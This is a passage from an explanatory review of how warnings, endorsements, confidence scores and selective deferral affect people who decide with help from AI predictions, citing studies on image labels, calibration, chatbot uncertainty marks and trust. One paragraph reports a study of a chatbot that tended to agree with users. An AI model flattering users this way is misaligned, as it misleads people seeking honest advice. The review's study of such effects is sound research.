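The size of the effect may also differ for forecasts, because readers of headlines judge whether a claim is true, while people using an algorithm's forecast decide how much to adjust it. The experiments are strong evidence that people draw conclusions from missing labels, but their percentages don't predict how much a person would adjust a sales forecast.

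### A true label can still mislead

Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, found a related effect with labels on AI-generated images. They showed 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union 24 social media posts. Half of the posts made true claims and half made false ones, and half of each kind had an AI-generated image. One group saw no labels. Another saw an "AI-Generated" label on every AI image. In a third group, one in three posts was mislabelled, so some AI images had no label and some human-made images were labelled "AI-Generated".

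The label indicates how an image was made, and a true story can have an AI-generated illustration, but people used the label to judge the story. The groups with labels believed false claims with AI images less, as intended, but they also believed true claims with AI images less and false claims with human-made images more. Overall, they became slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. The benefit was also small. People correctly rejected false claims with AI images 84.9% of the time with a label and 82.1% without one.

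People may make the same mistake with an outlier warning by taking it to mean that the prediction is wrong. They may then change good predictions on unusual cases and accept bad ones on ordinary cases.

People also struggled to tell whether the labels were accurate. Among those who had seen only correct labels, 49% thought that some human-made images had been wrongly labelled, compared with 53% of those who had seen such errors. Both groups used the labels to judge claims, which fits the earlier finding that people follow warning labels on news even when the labels are mistaken. These results suggest that users won't reliably notice when a detector starts to fail.

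The increased belief in false claims with unlabelled images may depend on the setting. Höltervennhoff and colleagues note that Altay and Gilardi found no such effect when they tested AI labels on text headlines.

### What changes with repeated use

Most of these experiments lasted less than an hour, and people may respond differently to their thousandth warning. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of people working with an algorithm's help and found that only 51 dealt with repeated exposure. They propose measuring three effects separately:

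- The immediate effect is the change when a person gets help for the first time.
- The habituation effect is the further change from having had help all along.
- The skilling effect is what remains when someone who is used to the help loses it.

The total effect of the help is the sum of the first two:

Total effect = immediate effect + habituation effect

Suppose that warnings reduce a manager's average deviation by 5 units on the first day. After a year, the manager has begun to click past them, and this habituation has shrunk the reduction to 2 units. A short experiment would have found the 5-unit reduction but missed the decline. The effect of warnings could also grow over time, if people gradually learn which ones deserve attention.

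Common trial designs can hide these changes. In many trials, the same person gets help on some cases but not others, and researchers compare the two sets of cases. But someone who has seen many warnings may start looking for unusual features on the cases without them. The comparison then understates how useful the warnings are. Wang and Baiocchi suggest a design in which some people always have the help, some never have it, and others start or stop at different times. On any given day, researchers can then compare people who have had warnings for months, people who are seeing their first, and people who have just lost them.

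## Is it better to mark a prediction, show its confidence or withhold it?

Instead of marking a prediction with a warning or an endorsement, a system can show a confidence score, or withhold the prediction when confidence is low. It can also decide familiar cases automatically and refer only the rest to a person. The best choice depends mostly on how accurate the person would be without the prediction, and on whether the system can detect its own errors.

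### Four designs for the same flat

The pricing formula values the 726-square-foot flat with three bathrooms at $1,516,000. Suppose the flat is worth $900,000 and a person would guess $800,000 without help. The choice to mark the prediction, show its confidence or withhold it affects how much weight the person gives the formula when they settle on a price. The weights here are invented.

| What the person sees | Weight on the formula | Final price | Error |
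|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 0.6 | $1,230,000 | $330,000 too high |
| Prediction with a warning | 0.4 | $1,086,000 | $186,000 too high |
| Prediction with a high confidence score | 0.8 | $1,373,000 | $473,000 too high |
| No prediction | 0 | $800,000 | $100,000 too low |
| Nothing, because the system sets the price | 1 | $1,516,000 | $616,000 too high |

The last row applies only if the system wrongly classifies the flat as familiar. Otherwise it would pass the flat to the person, with or without the prediction.

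Hiding the prediction works best here because the person's own guess is good. But someone who would guess $400,000 without the prediction would be $500,000 too low, while with the prediction and a warning they arrive at $846,000, only $54,000 too low. A bad prediction can offset a person's own mistake if the two errors go in opposite directions.

### Why a calibrated score can be wrong about outliers

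A classifier is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. Developers can use past cases to adjust the confidence of a poorly calibrated model. Agarwal and colleagues did this for a fact-checking AI by sorting its raw scores into 200 bins and replacing each score with the share of statements in its bin that were true.

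Calibration describes an average over a mix of cases. Suppose a model reports 90% confidence on 1,000 cases, of which 960 are inliers and 40 are outliers. It is right on 92% of the inliers and 42% of the outliers:

0.96 × 92% + 0.04 × 42% = 90%

The 90% score is correct for the group as a whole and nearly correct for inliers, but far too high for outliers. If the share of outliers rises to 30%, the model will be right on only 77% of cases in the group, but their score will still be 90%. Recalibrating the model would lower the score to 77% for every case in the group, which is too low for inliers and still too high for outliers.

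Developers may not notice such problems, because most tests measure only accuracy on a fixed dataset and rarely check the quality of the uncertainty estimates (*Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics*, 2023).

### What people do with a confidence score

Even a well-calibrated confidence score may not make people more accurate. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 people to guess whether individuals in 1994 US census data earned more than $50,000 a year, based on eight facts such as age and occupation. After each guess, participants could keep their answer or switch to a model's. Some also saw how many times out of ten the model was right on similar individuals.

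People used the confidence score sensibly. When the model's confidence was above 80%, people who saw the score chose the model's answer more often than those who didn't. When confidence was below 60%, they seemed to choose the model's answer less often. People who saw no score relied on the model about equally at every level of confidence.

But the score did not make final answers significantly more accurate. The model was right on 75% of the cases and participants on 65%, and it did better at every level of confidence. People mostly agreed with the model already when it was confident, and the cases where it was unsure were hard for them too, so their own guesses were no better than the model's. The experiment had only nine people in each of its eight groups, so it could have missed a small gain.

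Showing uncertainty can even make people follow a model more closely. In *When Does Uncertainty Matter?* (2020), McGrath, Mehta and colleagues asked 95 people, mainly students and researchers, to estimate monthly rents in Cambridge, Massachusetts, before and after seeing a model's prediction. Four of the five groups also saw a curve showing how likely different rents were under the model. The curve had a standard deviation of $80 in one group and $250 in the other three.

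The difference should have mattered a great deal. If a person's errors are independent of the model's, the best weight to give the model is

*w* = *s*(person)² ÷ [*s*(person)² + *s*(model)²]

where *s* is the standard deviation of each one's errors. Someone whose own errors have a standard deviation of $200 should give the model a weight of 0.86 with the narrow curve and 0.39 with a wide one.

People who saw the narrow curve ended up closest to the model's prediction, but those who saw a wide curve ended up at least as close as people who saw no curve. One of the wide curves had two peaks, with the model's prediction in the dip between them, so the curve showed that rent as unlikely. Perhaps people who see no curve imagine even larger errors and find any stated range reassuring.

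The differences between the groups were only marginally significant (*p* = 0.07). McGrath and colleagues also drew the curves by hand and treated the model's predictions as the true rents, so the experiment measured how much people followed the model, not whether they were right to. The experiment still gives designers a reason to test whether people read a wide range as a warning.

### Coloured text in a chatbot's answers

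A language model's answer can contain many separate claims, so a system can mark the doubtful ones and leave the rest unmarked. *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023) tested this with people who had to choose between two cars. The better car had more cargo space for its length.

In the first experiment, 90 people used either an ordinary search engine or a language-model search tool. On the last of five choices, the language-model tool tended to give one car's cargo space with the rear seats up, although the task required the figure with the seats down.

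| | Search engine | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per choice | 3.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| Correct on the four routine choices | 92% | 95% |
| Correct on the last choice | 93% | 47% |

The wrong figure was suspiciously small for a large car, but nobody who received it asked about it again. People who used the language model rated their results as reliable as people who used the search engine did.

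In the second experiment, 120 people used a language model that made the same kind of mistake on the last of three choices. For one group, the tool marked a measurement in red if the model had given it a probability of 50% or less, and in green if the probability was higher. A second group saw only the red marks, and a third saw none. On the last choice, 26% of people who saw no marks were correct, compared with 53% of those who saw only red marks and 58% of those who saw both colours.

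The green marks, a kind of endorsement, seem to have added little. With about 40 people in each group, a gap of five percentage points could easily be due to chance.

The red marks helped because people could check the figures. Among people who asked for the full comparison in their first question, these are the numbers who then asked a meaningful follow-up question:

| | Second choice (answer usually right) | Last choice (answer often wrong) |
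|---|---|---|
| No marks | 2 of 19 | 2 of 19 |
| Marks | 5 of 24 | 15 of 31 |

Spatharioti and colleagues gave the model the correct measurements for everything except the first question about the last choice, so asking a second question was likely to get the right answer. A real chatbot might repeat its mistake. Even though checking was unusually likely to help, more than 40% of the people who saw marks chose the wrong car.

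Marks that make an answer look well supported can lead people to trust it too much. In *HoT* (2025), highlights linked a language model's answer to the facts it used from the question. With the highlights, people checked answers about 15 seconds faster but were more likely to accept them. They judged 84% of the correct answers accurately but only 55% of the wrong ones. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that citations can also increase trust, even when they provide weak support.

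In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), some participants said that uncertainty marks on individual words showed them what to check. Others did not understand how the system calculated its certainty, or found that this certainty didn't always match the quality of the answers.

A banner that covers the whole conversation gives no such guidance. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) studied 2,610 people who discussed a real personal dilemma with a chatbot that tended to agree with them. Banners that disclosed this tendency reduced trust by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations but had little effect on how much the advice influenced people. A banner that said only that they were talking to an AI did not significantly change even their opinion of the chatbot.

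### Withholding the prediction

In *selective prediction*, a model answers the cases it is likely to get right and passes the others to a person. The designer must decide what to tell the person about those cases. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) studied this decision in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, using photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti, many of which contain no animal.

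The researchers' model gave each photograph a score from 0 to 1 for the presence of an animal. It sent a photograph to a person when the score fell within a chosen range, which happened with about 1% of photographs. The model's own classifications were correct for 57.7% of these photographs, compared with 97.8% of the rest. The researchers estimated that having people check only the photographs in that range would cut the human work from 302 hours a month to about three.

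They then asked 198 people to look for animals in 80 deferred photographs each, 20 with each of four messages. They chose the photographs so that the model was right on half of them. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the averages the researchers report.

| | Prediction hidden | Prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| No notice that the model had deferred | 58.4% correct | About 56.5% correct |
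| Notice that the model had deferred | 61.9% correct | About 59% correct |

People did best when they were told that the model had deferred but did not see its answer. Bondi and colleagues think this notice may have made people concentrate harder because they expected a difficult photograph. The study did not record how long people took, so this is a guess. But the notice did not indicate whether the photograph contained an animal, so it must have worked through effort or attention.

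The prediction did more harm when it was wrong than good when it was right. Without the notice, seeing a wrong prediction lowered accuracy by 8.7 percentage points, and seeing a correct one raised it by 5.1. People already agreed with most of the model's correct answers, so these could change fewer minds. If the model is right on a share *p* of the deferred photographs, showing its answers helps only when

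5.1*p* > 8.7(1 − *p*), so *p* > 0.63

At the 57.7% accuracy the model had on all deferred photographs, showing its answers would still do slight harm.

Bondi and colleagues do not expect these exact results to hold for other tasks. But radiologists also did worse with uncertain predictions in an experiment described in *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (Krass, 2025), an interview with Alex Moehring, one of the researchers. Compared with working without help, the more than 225 radiologists were more accurate when the AI was confident, especially that a patient did not have a disease, but less accurate when it was uncertain.

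One reason was the double counting of shared evidence described earlier. Suppose 10% of patients have a disease, and a shadow on the X-ray raises a doctor's estimate for one patient to 30%. The AI also says 30%, because of the same shadow. The correct estimate is still 30%, but a doctor who counts the shadow twice arrives at 62%:

Odds = (1/9) × (27/7)² ≈ 1.65, so the probability is 1.65 ÷ 2.65 ≈ 62%

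Here 27/7 is the factor by which the shadow multiplies the odds of disease. Hiding the AI's figure would have prevented the mistake.

Selective prediction can fail on outliers when deferral depends on the model's own confidence score. If the model is confidently wrong about an unusual photograph, the case never reaches a person. A separate detector of unusual inputs could send such cases to a person, though it would be subject to the false alarms and misses discussed earlier.

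### Leaving confident cases to the system

Agarwal and colleagues compared several of these designs in one experiment. Participants judged whether statements from Wikipedia were true and could search the web for evidence. An AI based on GPT-4o gave a calibrated probability that each statement was true.

In the first stage, 1,501 people saw this probability, *x*, for every statement. The researchers measured *V*(*x*), the share of statements that people classified correctly when they saw the probability *x*. A system that simply follows the AI is right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. It should therefore decide by itself when

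max(*x*, 1 − *x*) > *V*(*x*)

This was the case when *x* was below 0.33 or above 0.69. Between those values, people did better than the AI. At *x* = 0.5, for example, they were right 62% of the time, while the AI's assessment was no better than chance.

About 2,000 other people tested five designs in the second stage:

| Who decides | What people see | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The system when the AI is confident, people otherwise | The AI's exact probability | 74.9% |
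| The system when the AI is confident, people otherwise | Only the average probability for the cases they receive | 74.7% |
| People | One of three probabilities, like a traffic light | 72.5% |
| People | The AI's exact probability | 72.3% |
| People | Only the share of true statements in the whole set | 68.9% |

The system alone would have been right 73.3% of the time. The best design did better because people improved accuracy on uncertain statements.

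The third and fourth rows suggest that a simple mark can work as well as a detailed score. People in the "traffic light" design saw 24%, 57% or 81% instead of the exact figure, and they were just as accurate. But they still saw numbers, so the result doesn't show that words or colours would work as well.

In the first two rows, showing or hiding the AI's probability on uncertain statements made almost no difference. A probability near 50% gives little guidance on a yes-or-no question. An uncertain price forecast can still be useful, because even a rough figure may rule out most prices, so hiding it could do more harm.

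### The challenge to endorsements

If a case is safe enough to endorse, a person may have nothing to add. Someone who follows every endorsement gets the same results as an automatic system, but more slowly, and ignoring some of them will often mean replacing a correct answer with a wrong one.

This happened with the fact-checkers. When they saw a probability of 81%, they were right 78% of the time, but would have been right 81% of the time had they always answered "true". Automating the confident cases raised accuracy by 2.6 percentage points compared with showing people every probability, and cut the average human time per statement from 45 seconds to 20.

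People spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI gave a probability of 100% than when it gave 50%, but this did only modest damage. Their overconfidence in their own information was a bigger problem. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting people's neglect of the AI would raise it by only 0.1. An endorsement that only repeats how good the AI is may therefore address the smaller problem.

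In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, people also did much worse than they could have done by following the AI. They knew it had been right about 76% of the time, but after seeing its answers they were right only 49.8% of the time.

Better AI makes the challenge stronger. Agarwal and colleagues used their measurements of *V*(*x*) to predict what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, with access to the web:

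| Who decides | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|
| People, with the AI's probability | 83.0% |
| The system alone | 86.4% |
| The system on confident cases, people on the other 13.9% | 86.7% |

People still receive about one statement in seven but add almost nothing to overall accuracy. The AI is also more accurate than it appears, since 12 of 20 apparent errors the researchers checked came from wrong or ambiguous labels in the data.

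### When endorsements may still be worth having

A society may want people to make the final decision even if this makes decisions somewhat less accurate, as Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge. In some professions, a named person must also answer for mistakes. The relevant comparison is then between people with and without the AI's help. Showing people the AI's probability raised their accuracy from 68.9% to 72.3%. Endorsements could also help people keep good predictions, as they did in *Warnings and Endorsements*. But a person who approves every prediction does little to catch mistakes, even if they can be blamed for them.

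The system's confidence may also be wrong. In the earlier example, a calibrated model with 90% confidence was right on 92% of inliers and 42% of outliers. Suppose people who see its endorsed answers are right on 90% of inliers and 60% of outliers. If *s* is the share of outliers, people do better than the automatic system when

90 − 30*s* > 92 − 50*s*, so *s* > 0.10

When 4% of cases are outliers, automation is slightly more accurate than people. When 30% are outliers, people are right 81% of the time and the system 77%. Keeping people involved can therefore protect accuracy if outliers become more common. This works only if people still notice unusual cases after many correct endorsements, which is doubtful given the drop in effort.

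People may also have information that the system lacks, such as that a flat has a leaking roof. They can still use it to correct a prediction that comes with an endorsement, but not if the decision is automated.

Sending uncertain cases to people can improve accuracy very little. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, compared people with GPT-5-mini on questions about general knowledge, long documents, deception and other subjects. The AI alone was right 68.9% of the time. Using confidence to choose between its answer and the human one raised this to only 69.3%.

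People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the questions, which limited the possible gain. The system also couldn't identify those questions, because the AI's confidence was similar whether it was right or wrong. On the questions where it was least confident, the AI was right 37.7% of the time, compared with 28.4% for people without help, so handing all of these questions to people would have made the results worse. When people saw the AI's two most likely answers with explanations, they were right 38.3% of the time, mainly because they adopted correct suggestions. They were not significantly better at catching its mistakes.

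### Fitting the help to the person's trust

All these designs treat everyone alike, but a signal that restrains one person may be unnecessary for another. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, adapted the help to each person's current trust in the AI. Doctors diagnosed patients, and other participants answered school science questions. After each of 30 problems, they learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

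Doctors' trust in the AI strongly affected whether they accepted its diagnoses. Doctors with high trust accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when trust was lower. Doctors with low trust rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% when trust was higher.

When trust was below 5, the system added an explanation in favour of the AI's answer. When it was above 8, the system gave reasons why the answer might be wrong. In one experiment, 60 people answered science questions with help from a real language model, and half of them received these explanations:

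| At moments of low or high trust | No added explanation | Explanation fitted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers | 58.4% | 67.8% |
| Rejected correct advice when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Accepted wrong advice when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |

These figures cover only problems where the person first disagreed with the AI. In the experiments with a simulated AI, explanations shown every time generally helped less than explanations adapted to the person's level of trust. A forced ten-second pause also helped people with high trust, but a message that the AI was "thinking" did not help people with low trust.

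The method requires a measure of how much a person trusts the AI, and few people at work would want to rate their trust after every case. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from earlier answers and results, but none of their methods reliably identified moments of low or high trust. Their participants also learned the correct answer immediately, which rarely happens with a loan or a sales forecast.

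A person's level of trust and the unusualness of a case can call for opposite signals. A system that responds only to trust would give someone who distrusts the pricing formula an argument in favour of its price for the flat with three bathrooms, even though their distrust is justified in that case. The system could avoid this by first checking whether the case is unusual, and by adding supporting explanations only to predictions it has good reason to endorse.
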